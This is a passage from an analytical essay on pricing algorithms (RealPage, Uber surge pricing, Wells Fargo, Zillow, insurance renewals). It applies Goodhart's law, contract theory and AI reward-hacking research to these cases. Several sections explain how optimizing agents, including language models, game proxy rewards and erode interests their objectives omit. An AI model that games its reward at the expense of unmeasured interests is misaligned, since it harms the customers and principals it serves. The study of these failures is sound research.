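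The $25 estimate warrants caution because the researchers could not see the algorithms and the data end before RealPage launched AI Revenue Management in 2020. In slides for a February 2026 conference, Calder-Wang and Kim stress that their work is "not forensic evidence of collusion". Shared information can also change rents without collusion, and Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are trying to separate the two effects in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026).

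Economists also disagree about how much landlords could gain by coordinating. An article in PYMNTS, drawing on a model by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, points out that nearly full buildings have little room for tenants who leave a more expensive competitor. Coordination therefore suppresses less competition and adds less to rents, which could explain why the $25 estimate is fairly small. By the same reasoning, a landlord can have an innocent motive for leaving an apartment empty, because a tenant who will pay more may come along next month.

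RealPage's incentives are unclear too. The economist Joseph Harrington argues that software sellers should want to recommend competitive prices, because inflated prices could deter new customers. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that the gain from coordination grows with the number of users, so a seller could use that gain to keep its existing customers.

### What the landlords paid

In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed a series of class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). On 15 October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements under which 41 landlords and management companies, including Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, will pay a total of $359.9 million. They deny wrongdoing, and the court has not ruled on the allegations.

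IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that about $222 million will be left for renters after lawyers' fees and other approved deductions, but before administrative costs. The formula for dividing the money uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. The landlords also agreed to change their business practices, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

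The District of Columbia sued separately. In June 2026, two landlords agreed to pay it $1.4 million and change their pricing practices (Brown 2026, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*). In September, two more agreed to pay $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

These payments may still be smaller than what landlords gained. If coordination raised rent by $25 a month on 4.2 million apartments, it would have brought landlords about $105 million a month. The $359.9 million settlement equals roughly three and a half months of those gains, while the class action covers rent paid over more than seven years. The comparison is rough because the $105 million includes landlords that haven't settled and applies a 2019 estimate from ten cities to the whole country and period. It also leaves out the landlords' legal bills and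 any loss of goodwill among their tenants. The renters' claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants are continuing, so the total could still rise.

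## Which kind of Goodhart failure each case was

A measure can stop being a good guide for several reasons, and each calls for a different fix. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization destroys the statistical link between a proxy and the goal that "the optimizer intends". They describe four types, which often occur together.

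### The four types

A regressional failure happens because choosing the option with the best score also favors options whose scores are too high by error. Suppose a house buyer estimates its margin on thousands of houses. True margins average zero, and half of the variance in the estimates is error. If margins and errors are independent and follow bell curves, houses with an estimated margin of $20,000 will earn $10,000 on average.

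The buyer can correct for this by halving each estimate, so *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates this type of failure the easiest to beat. The correction can also change which house looks best. If only a fifth of the variance in another group of estimates is error, a $15,000 estimate from that group falls to $12,000, which is still more than the $10,000 left from the $20,000 estimate.

As a buyer gets pickier, the estimates become less useful for telling which of the remaining houses is better, but the average true margin keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case. Rare, enormous errors are worse. If one house in a thousand has an extra zero in its recorded floor area, nearly all the houses with the highest estimated margins will be ones with that error. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*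 (2024), if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, higher scores among the top options go with worse results.

In an extremal failure, the link between proxy and goal holds in the usual range and fails outside it. The shop from the first section expects to sell 40 units at a price of 40 and make a profit of 800. But it has never charged more than 35, and a rival sells the same product for 36. If the shop sells only 10 units at 40, it makes 200, compared with 750 at a price of 35.

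A causal failure happens when someone raises a measure without raising what it stood for. A hotel notices that its best weeks are when it is nearly full. In those weeks a conference is in town, and the hotel sells 95 rooms at $150. In an ordinary week it sells 70 rooms at $120 and takes in $8,400. If its pricing program fills 95 rooms in an ordinary week by cutting the rate to $80, the hotel takes in $7,600 and has 25 more rooms to clean.

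Causal and regressional failures can look alike in the results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a scoring program that favors long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting answers with high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

In an adversarial failure, other people exploit the target. If a shop's program matches the lowest price it finds online, a customer can post a fake listing at 5 and then buy at that price. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases in which an agent meets the principal's incentive in an unintended way. They call these cobra effects, after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

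*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad and that regressional errors don't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The first objection matters here because the adversarial category covers both outsiders who cheat a firm and managers who chase their own targets.

### Testing the labels on the five cases

Surge pricing during emergencies doesn't fit Manheim and Garrabrant's account of extremal failure, in which the optimizer itself pushes the system into unfamiliar territory, as the shop did by charging 40. Uber's program didn't cause the emergencies. At London Bridge it priced rides as it would have on any busy Saturday, so the fares weren't extreme either. The emergency had changed what the public thought of a high fare.

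The label is still useful because it rules out adding more records of ordinary Saturdays as a remedy, since these would not have taught the program anything about an attack. A simpler explanation is that the objective never included goodwill, and an emergency was the first time this mattered enough for anyone to notice.

The posting order at Wells Fargo is the clearest causal failure. Fee revenue normally rises when more customers use a service, but the bank raised it by sorting the same payments differently. Veronica Gutierrez would have been $23.59 short in either order, but she paid four fees instead of one because of the bank's sorting. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure metric manipulation, and compare it to a teacher changing students' grades.

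Renewal pricing fits the causal label less well. An insurer might reasonably take a high margin on long-standing customers as a sign that it serves them well. Price walking raises that margin without changing the cover or the cost of providing it. But the extra margin is real money, so margin is still a good measure if the insurer wanted only this year's profit. The label applies only if the insurer also used margin as a sign of trust or future business. Renewal pricing also has an adversarial element, since customers who switch every year can keep collecting introductory discounts that insurers meant as an investment in a long relationship.

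If Zillow counts as a single actor, its purchase target is a causal failure, because managers raised offers to get more homeowners to accept. If the executives who set the target and the managers who pursued it count as separate actors, it is a cobra effect. Adverse selection among homeowners is a different kind of adversarial problem, and it would have remained even without overlays.

Economists still dispute whether rent-setting software failed at all. If it only detected demand faster, landlords got what they wanted and no Goodhart label applies. If it raised rents because many landlords used it, the closest match is causal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate with a wind farm. A developer chooses a site by measuring wind speed, but enough windmills in one area change the wind. Similarly, a program that learns how tenants respond to one building's rent may mispredict their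 response once it also sets the rents next door. However, the developer can lose money from such a change, whereas landlords gain from it unless they have to pay for it in court.

| Case | Most likely reading | Repair | Other reading | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge pricing | Extremal | Detect emergencies and suspend the rule | Goodwill missing from the objective | Count the cost of steep fares every day |
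| Renewal pricing | Causal | Measure trust separately from renewals | Adversarial, by frequent switchers | Restrict repeat introductory discounts |
| Posting order | Causal | Reject changes that raise fees without adding a service | Deliberate choice by executives | Enforcement from outside the bank |
| Purchase targets | Causal | Count only houses resold within the loss limit | Adversarial, by owners or managers | Inspect before offering, and change the managers' incentives |
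| Rents | Causal, if the software coordinated landlords | Keep competitors' data and shared rules out of the software | No failure, only better forecasts | None |

A classification by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), comes closer to identifying what an objective left out, which none of the four types does. In a misweighting error, the objective includes the right things in the wrong proportions. In an ontological error, it uses the wrong quantity to represent an idea, as when Zillow treated purchases as a sign of a healthy business. In a scope error, it covers too little time or space, like a renewal formula that counts only one year's margin.

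### When optimizing a proxy starts to hurt

AI researchers study the same problem under the name of reward hacking. The reward is the score that a system tries to maximize, and a policy is its rule for choosing actions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true objective hackable if there are two policies, *a* and *b*, for which

proxy(*a*) < proxy(*b*) and true(*a*) > true(*b*)

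In other words, moving from *a* to *b* improves the score but makes the actual outcome worse. Revenue and profit in the example shop are hackable because cutting the price from 40 to 30 raises revenue from 1,600 to 1,800 but lowers profit from 800 to 600.

Suppose the shop allows only prices of 20, 24 and 28. Revenue and profit now rise together, so the pair is unhackable. But the pair becomes hackable if the program may also vary its price at random. If it charges 28 in three weeks out of five and 20 in the others, it averages 1,715 in revenue and 307 in profit. A constant price of 24 brings in more revenue, 1,728, but less profit, 288.

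Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a system can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions, even within a small range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective gives every policy the same score, which makes the proxy useless.

Hackable pairs are often harmless in practice. A program that maximizes revenue over the three prices will charge 28 every week, which is also the most profitable choice. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that one can't tell from hackability whether the resulting behavior will be good or bad.

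Their example of a cleaning robot is more useful for deciding what an objective can leave out. The owner of a three-room house cares equally about each room. Rewarding the robot for only two of the rooms is safe, because it never prefers a worse result to a better one. Rewarding it for only the attic is unsafe, because it would then rather clean the attic than both other rooms. Roughly, an objective can safely leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes. A ride-hailing company may be able to leave out goodwill on an ordinary evening, but not during a siege.

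Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a more forgiving definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, the way things were done before. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true objective under that policy, and hacking occurs if optimizing it leaves the principal worse off than the base policy did. Raising the shop's price from 28 to 30 is not hacking because profit rises from 512 to 600, although the shop could have made 800 at 40.

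By this standard, Zillow's overlays count as hacking if its earlier offers would have earned more in the same months.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studied how the harm grows as optimization gets stronger, using many small simulated worlds with random true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as the system pursued the proxy harder. That figure comes from random toy worlds, so it doesn't estimate how often pricing programs fail. The drop was less severe for systems that gave most weight to immediate rewards. The paper also presents a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the drop, but using it requires some idea of how far the proxy is from the true reward.

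Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied systems that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. They proved that, under certain conditions, true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction only once as the number of answers grows.

Pricing examples can follow the same patterns, though the theorem doesn't cover them. In the shop example, profit rises all the way as the program moves the price from 20 to the revenue-maximizing 30. With a rival at 36, profit rises and then collapses as the price goes up. In the Zillow example, where each 1% added to the offer attracts 30 more sellers, any increase lowers expected monthly profit, and the first 1% cuts it from $800,000 to about $582,000.

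These results assume that the objective is wrong, but the system's model of the world can also be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model of the environment exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The shop's faulty demand line was exploitable because it made a price of 45 look better than 30. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when a system has a wide range of policies. It also shows that any such reversal could have come from a wrong objective instead, so a bad result alone can't show whether the forecast or the objective was wrong.

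Capability also matters, but less in these five cases than the theory might suggest. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that most known reward hacking is benign, but that a fixed objective based only on outcomes becomes catastrophic once a system is capable enough. It concludes that limiting capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces value. Its conditions for catastrophe involve AI systems far more powerful than a pricing program. At Wells Fargo, a sorting rule caused the damage, and the optimizing was done by the people who chose it.

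### Did managers simply want the revenue?

Wells Fargo executives knew what largest-first posting would do to customers because Ken Zimmerman had told them. Insurers estimated which customers were unlikely to leave and charged them more. The fault in such cases may seem to be intent, and a better objective may seem pointless because the people in charge would not have adopted it.

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition partly supports this objection. It refers to the goal that the optimizer intends, so if the executives wanted fee revenue and got it, no link between proxy and goal broke. The causal label then applies only if the bank had wider goals than the executives who made the decision. Zimmerman's objections suggest that it did, but his superiors had heard those objections and had given customers very little weight rather than forgotten about them.

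The objection is weaker elsewhere. Nobody at Zillow wanted to lose money on houses. Uber's staff defended the Sydney fares but dropped them within an hour. Renewal pricing is in between, because a manager can choose to maximize margin without ever deciding that a loyal customer should pay £75 more than a new one with the same risk. A manager who has seen the prices and left the program running no longer has that excuse.

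How quickly a firm stops a harmful practice after learning about the harm is some evidence of what it wanted. Zillow stopped buying homes within months, while Wells Fargo was still reordering card purchases nine years after it started doing so in California. But stopping cost Uber only a few hours of fares, and it would have cost Wells Fargo tens of millions of dollars a year. A slow response may therefore show only that the practice was profitable.

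The distinction matters most for prevention, because a firm that made a mistake will welcome a better objective, but a firm that wanted the result has to be stopped by somebody else. The UK's ban on price walking and the order against Wells Fargo came from outside the firms. Even a well-meaning firm may need outside pressure if its competitors would gain by continuing the practice.

### Whose interests count

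The formal definitions take the true objective as given, so they don't specify whose interests it should include. That choice changes which of the five cases count as failures.

If only the owners' money counts, Zillow failed badly, because its shareholders bore the loss. Uber's surges were a smaller failure, because the refunds and bad publicity probably cost more than the extra fares brought in. Price walking was probably not a failure for insurers, at least while it was legal.

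Wells Fargo may even have made a net gain. It expected two of its changes to bring in $80 million a year nationwide. If that forecast held for the eight years before the trial, the changes earned about $640 million, compared with a refund of $203 million. This comparison is rough because the refund covered only California. Landlords' settlements may also be smaller than their gains if the software did coordinate rents.

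A firm also has a duty to obey the law, even when breaking it is profitable. If breaching that duty counts as a failure, Wells Fargo's deception was a failure however much the bank earned from it, and the rent software was a failure if the landlords' coordination was illegal. Otherwise, a firm whose fine was smaller than its gains would have to call the result a success.

A firm's true objective can also include customers' interests for their own sake, not only because customers who leave or sue cost it money. Price walking then becomes a failure as well, because customers who rarely switched paid for discounts that mostly went to others. But each interest added to the true objective makes a narrow proxy harder to trust. Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward for a narrow task will invariably be hackable when it is treated as a stand-in for broad human values.

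The best standard for judging a firm's pricing program is the firm's own wider interests, with the law treated as an obligation and not an expense. The standard also includes the firm's promises, so IAG's alleged practice of raising premiums before applying loyalty discounts would be a failure even if every customer stayed. Price walking without such promises is harder to count against the firm. The practice paid for introductory discounts, so a single insurer that stopped would have had to charge new customers more than its rivals did. The problem therefore fell to the regulator, which could change the rules for every insurer at once.

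## How rewarding one measured task distorts the others

Employers faced this problem long before pricing software existed, because paying people by results means choosing which results to count. Teaching is the standard example. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to drill the tested skills and spend less time on creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

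Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employees earn a fixed wage even when their employer could measure their output and pay for it. The usual answer was that workers dislike having their income depend on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that a bonus for one task pulls effort away from tasks the employer can't measure.

### A bonus for one task out of two

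Suppose a salesperson divides her time between selling, which the firm can measure, and looking after existing customers, which it can't. Call the hours she spends *m* and *u*. The firm's benefit is *B*(*m*, *u*), and the effort costs her *C*(*m*, *u*). Since the firm sees only a noisy record of *m*, it can pay her a fixed sum plus a bonus of *b* for each unit on that record. Together, the two sides gain

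*B*(*m*, *u*) − *C*(*m*, *u*) − ½*r**b*²σ²

σ² is the variance of the noise and *r* is how strongly she dislikes risk, so the last term is the cost of letting luck affect her income. The fixed sum drops out because it only moves money between the two sides.

She keeps adding selling hours until another hour costs her *b* in effort. She adds hours of customer care until another hour costs her nothing, since care earns no bonus. If the tasks compete for her energy, a larger bonus means more selling and less care. Let *k* be the hours of care she drops for each extra hour of selling. If risk doesn't bother her, the best bonus is

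*b* = (value of an hour of selling) − *k* × (value of an hour of care)

If selling is worth $40 an hour to a firm, care is worth $60 an hour, and an employee drops half an hour of care for each extra hour of selling, the best bonus is $10 for each hour of selling. A firm that ignored the lost care would offer $40.

If care is worth $100 an hour, the formula gives a bonus of −$10, so the firm would rather discourage selling. But if she can leave sales unrecorded, a negative bonus is useless and the firm does best to pay none. If looking after customers makes selling easier, *k* is negative and the firm should offer more than $40. If she dislikes risk, the bonus shrinks toward zero in every case.

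### When the best bonus is nothing

Holmstrom and Milgrom model a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. The model assumes that the builder likes working up to some number of hours, that an hour spent on finishing on time is as tiring as an hour spent on care, and that the job is worthless if done with no care. Under those assumptions a fixed payment is best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

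Suppose he is happy to work eight hours a day, and the value of the job is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. On a fixed wage he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he follows the homeowner's instructions and spends four hours on each, for a value of 4 × 4 = 16. With a bonus for speed, however small, he spends every hour on speed. Even if he works ten hours, the value is 0 × 10 = 0.

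This result is extreme because it assumes that both tasks are equally tiring. When switching between them is harder, the earlier formula usually gives a smaller bonus rather than none. The reasoning still fits building contracts, since penalties for late completion are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, and rare in home remodeling.

When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. The restaurants were otherwise very similar. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses part of its future value, so strong rewards for today's sales are fairly safe. An employed manager doesn't own that future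 value, and a sales bonus would tempt her to sacrifice it for current sales.

A revenue-maximizing pricing program has the franchisee's strong incentive to sell today and the employed manager's lack of a stake in the future.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest grouping tasks by how easy they are to measure, then giving the easily measured ones to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another. A firm could let a program set routine prices and leave emergencies, fees and renewal terms to a person. This works only to the extent that the tasks can be separated, which is difficult because a price often affects both revenue and trust.

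### Baker's formula

A performance measure can do harm even when it contains no noise. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by the risk they impose and how far they distort effort. In a version of the model without risk, the distortion can be calculated exactly.

Suppose a manager has two ways of raising revenue. She can improve the product, or she can add charges that customers notice only later. Her effort on them is *e* = (*e*₁, *e*₂). Three assumptions complete the model:

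- The value to the firm is *f*·*e*, which means *f*₁*e*₁ + *f*₂*e*₂.
- The measure is *g*·*e*, and she earns *b* times the measure plus a fixed sum.
- Effort costs her half its squared length, ½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²).

She chooses *e* to maximize *b*(*g*·*e*) − ½(*e*·*e*). Another unit of the first activity adds *bg*₁ to her pay and *e*₁ to her costs, so she stops at *e*₁ = *bg*₁. The same holds for the second activity, so *e* = *bg*.

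The firm has to pay her enough to cover her effort, so it cares about value minus effort cost. Substituting *e* = *bg* gives

*b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²(*g*·*g*)

This rises with *b* at first and then falls. Its slope, *f*·*g* − *b*(*g*·*g*), reaches zero at

*b* = (*f*·*g*) ÷ (*g*·*g*)

Now let each unit of either activity add 1 to revenue, so *g* = (1, 1). An improvement is worth 1 to the firm, but a late charge costs it 0.5 overall because of the lost goodwill, so *f* = (1, −0.5). Then *f*·*g* is 0.5, *g*·*g* is 2, and the best bonus is 0.25.

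| Bonus | Effort on each activity | Value to the firm | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

Any bonus above 0.5 is worse than none. If the firm could direct her effort itself, it would choose *e* = *f*, which means one unit of improvement and the removal of half a unit of existing charges. The net gain would be 0.625, ten times the gain from the best bonus.

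The share of the possible gain that a measure can deliver is the squared cosine of the angle between *f* and *g*, here 0.1. Doubling both numbers in *g* halves the best bonus and leaves the gain unchanged. A firm therefore gains more from finding a measure whose *g* is closer in direction to *f* than from tuning the bonus. If it could also count the late charges, it could pay 1 per unit of revenue, subtract 1.5 per unit of charges, and get the full possible gain of 0.625.

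According to *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026), a company may also do best to appoint a manager who is biased toward the activity it measures badly, because it can then reward profit strongly without distorting her choices. In the example, a manager who dislikes each late charge as much as losing 1.5 could safely earn a bonus of 1.

### When the agent is software

Software doesn't fear risk, so the risk term disappears. Distortion remains, because Baker's example never involved risk.

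The remedy of a weak bonus is harder to apply to a pricing program. Multiplying the program's objective by 0.25 changes nothing, since the price that maximizes revenue also maximizes a quarter of it. In Baker's model a smaller bonus works only because the manager weighs it against the cost of effort. If effort cost a hundredth as much, the manager would do a hundred times as much of both activities. The best bonus would still be 0.25, but a bonus of 1 would now lose 50 instead of 0.5. A program that can test thousands of prices a night is much closer to the case where effort costs little than a salesperson is.

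Anything that limits how far the program pursues its objective, such as small price steps, corresponds to a weak bonus. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats a language model as the agent and its reward as a contract. The agent's response includes entropy regularization, a term that favors spreading choices over several options instead of always taking the one with the highest score. This term limits how far the model pursues the reward, as fatigue does for a person, so the size of the reward matters again.

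Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder does some careful work on a fixed wage because he doesn't mind working, but a pricing program with nothing to maximize has no basis for choosing one price over another. Any protection for an unmeasured interest therefore has to come from the program's objective or its limits. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* makes a similar point about AI agents in general. People program the agent's values, so any conflict with the principal comes from objectives that nobody can specify completely. Better objectives would not remove the whole problem, because the agent may still have information that the principal lacks.

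One advantage of software is that a firm can give a pricing program any penalty it likes and rewrite its objective overnight. An employee can refuse a new contract, and contract theory usually assumes that she never has to pay her employer. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) keeps this assumption about payment even for simulated agents that learn by trial and error.

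### Objectives as incomplete contracts

The ideal contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation, but nobody can write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

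Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match reasons why contracts have gaps to reasons why AI objectives do. People fail to foresee every situation, and working out the terms takes time and money. Some terms are useless because no court could check them, much as some goals are useless to a designer because no known technique can teach them to a system. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose and plan to fill it once they know more. The two conclude that wrong objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should look for the best incomplete objective.

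One lesson for AI from economics comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom. A self-driving car can be rewarded for arriving quickly, but it is hard to reward it for letting other drivers merge. Its designers may therefore have to reward speed less than they could, or leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

The other lesson is that when a contract can't cover everything, it is sometimes better to sell the business to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of her decisions. The software equivalent is to reward a system for the firm's wider results. A program that tags photographs on a social network might also earn or lose reward according to the size of the network, advertising revenue and bad publicity. These results are noisy, which is the main reason an employee wouldn't want her pay to depend on them, but this matters less for software because it is indifferent to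 risk. The results also arrive late, however, and when a program changes prices every night, it is hard to identify which price caused a customer to leave six months later.

### What happens to interests that the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes applies these ideas to an agent that keeps optimizing. The eventual harm that it predicts depends on demanding conditions:

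- The principal always wants more of every attribute, and limited resources prevent having more of all of them at once.
- The agent improves its score all the way to the highest possible value, or without end if there is no highest value.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes the result either impossible or bad for the principal.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage.

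The third condition typically holds if increasing an attribute adds less to the principal's welfare, per unit of resources used, the more of that attribute there already is. If the condition fails, an agent could pursue at least one incomplete objective forever while the principal's welfare keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate how the harm develops with a recommendation website whose owner cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. The site's objective includes only revenue and engagement.

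At first, optimizing raises welfare a lot, to a maximum of 20 when all four attributes reach 5. But the program keeps going until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two attributes are at 0. Welfare is then 14.1, lower than at the start. It stops falling there only because no attribute in this example can drop below zero. If well-being could go far below zero without freeing many resources, the loss could be much larger.

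They offer two remedies, which can be combined. The agent could keep the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in its score is a real gain, but this is hard if nobody has a list of them. The principal could also check in regularly and update the objective to contain the attributes it would gain most from improving at that moment, relative to the resources they use. On the website, these are revenue and engagement at the start. Once all four attributes stand at 5, changing the objective no longer helps, and the owner should switch the optimization off.

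Regular updates work only if the agent moves slowly compared with the person checking it and doesn't waste resources. If it might destroy much well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, only switching it off at once guarantees against loss. A quarterly review is therefore poor protection against a program that reprices every minute, unless something else limits how far prices can move between reviews.

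### Contract theory for AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI agents. In their version, an agent's behavior depends partly on the score it receives and partly on aims it absorbed in training. These aims correspond to the builder's willingness to do careful work without being paid for it, and a simple pricing program has none. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into any kind of quality that the score omits.

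The theorem doesn't determine the size of the shortfall, which can vary widely. Suppose a firm cares equally about revenue and customer care, the quality of each grows with the square root of effort, and the agent has 100 units of effort. The ideal split is 50 and 50. If half of the agent's motivation comes from a score that counts only revenue, and the rest from the firm's own goals, the agent splits its effort 80 and 20, and the firm loses about 5% of the possible total. If the score accounts for 90% of the motivation, the split is 99 and 1, and the loss is about 23%.

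Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse, because each new tool can be misused alone or in combination with any other. If all pairs matter, three tools, such as email, payments and price controls, give six things to check, ten give 55, and 30 give 465. A firm that adds four checks per tool would cover everything with three tools, 40 of 55 with ten, and about a quarter with 30. They ran no experiments, but the claim is easy to test by giving the same model more tools and seeing whether unscored quality gets worse.

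A firm could instead judge everything at once with an overall score. Such a score fails if it weighs things wrongly, but that is a practical problem with the particular score. Wang and Huang argue that any single score controls very little because it carries only one dimension of feedback. Their argument is weak because the principal's true objective in their own model is also a single number, and an agent that maximized it would do exactly what the principal wants.

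Other researchers study agents that a firm buys as a service. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) summarizes a model by Sreenivas and Larson in which the agent chooses both a technology and an amount of effort, such as how many tokens (small chunks of text) to process. Tokens cost money, so effort is costly again, and the strength of the incentive matters as it does for an employee.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* is about agents that work for the same person for weeks. It treats tenure, reputation and the right to keep a memory as possible rewards. It points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behavior can respond to it, so it proposes measuring the response instead of assuming one. For example, telling a language model that it will lose its job for overcharging customers may or may not change the prices it sets.

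### Courts, norms and the vase

People often work under incomplete contracts without disaster, partly because they are also bound by unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, knowing that she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel guilty. If she and her employer disagreed about what the contract required, a court could decide.

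Human contracts contain implied terms, which courts and social norms supply when the written terms don't cover a situation. A shop assistant whose boss tells her to raise revenue understands, without being told, that this doesn't mean slipping extra items into customers' bags.

A pricing program can't pay damages, and losing a customer's respect doesn't affect it. Courts can punish only the firm that uses it, usually after the harm, and the firm then has to turn the ruling into code. A shopkeeper could follow New York's ban on "unconscionably excessive" prices as written, but Uber needed a formula. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that external penalties are hard to transfer to AI, but they think something like guilt might transfer better. A system could learn to predict which actions a community would condemn and count them as a loss.

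They advise against writing a fixed list of norms into the system, because norms depend on circumstances. Knocking over the vase may be fine if the boxes hold urgent medical equipment, but wrong again if the patients consider the vase sacred. Language models have a better chance of learning such distinctions than older software, because their training text includes a huge number of human judgments about right and wrong conduct. Under the proposal, the agent must predict disapproval and also give that prediction enough weight in its choices to override the profit it would give up.

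Human agents can fail at that second step too, as Wells Fargo's executives did when they overruled Ken Zimmerman.

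## Measuring the trust and retention costs that short experiments miss

A firm has to estimate the cost of lost trust before its pricing program can allow for it. The standard tool is an A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to two groups, shows each group a different price and compares what they spend. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups is good evidence that the price caused it.

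That evidence covers only the period of the test, which is usually short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 people from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants said that typical experiments last between three days and three months, but the results their companies care about take a quarter or a year to appear. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 13 organizations, which found that most experiments ran for two weeks or less.

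### The price that wins in two weeks

Suppose that each unit by which the example shop's price exceeds its cost destroys 20 of future goodwill a week, because some customers later buy less or stop coming. The shop would then want to maximize

(*p* − 20) × (120 − 2*p*) − 20 × (*p* − 20)

As the price rises, this total changes at a rate of 140 − 4*p*, which reaches zero at a price of 35.

| Price | Weekly profit | Goodwill lost | Total |
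|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| 35 | 750 | 300 | 450 |
| 40 | 800 | 400 | 400 |

A two-week test measures only the profit, so it favors 40.

A much longer test could produce the same error. Suppose the shop raises its price from 35 to 40, and the extra weekly loss of goodwill rises evenly from 2 in the first week to 100 in the fiftieth. The higher price brings in 50 more profit every week, which exceeds the loss of goodwill for the first 24 weeks. The accumulated gain does not fall to zero until week 49. After that the shop is worse off by 50 a week for as long as it keeps the price.

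Goodwill losses can take time to appear because many customers get few chances to leave. Someone with a yearly insurance policy may not react to a high price until the next renewal. Customers also need time to notice that a service has become more expensive or more annoying and to change their habits. A longer test would catch both effects.

Running the experiment longer doesn't help when the harm spreads to the comparison group. A customer who pays 40 may complain to a friend who pays 35, and if both buy less, the difference between the groups understates the damage. A newspaper story about the shop's prices would reach both groups. The shop could reduce the effect of complaints between friends by charging everyone in a town the same price and comparing towns, but a national scandal would still reach every town.

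Short tests can also exaggerate the harm. Xu (2026), in *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, randomly set different base prices on more than 800 vending machines for three to six months. Fewer people came to the machines right after a price increase, but the number of visitors then recovered. A seller who ended the test after the first weeks would have overestimated the loss.

### A discount that put off the best customers

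Managers often say they avoid changing prices for fear of antagonizing customers. *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (Anderson and Simester, 2010) tested this fear in a 28-month randomized experiment with more than 50,000 customers. A price cut caused harm by upsetting people who had already paid more.

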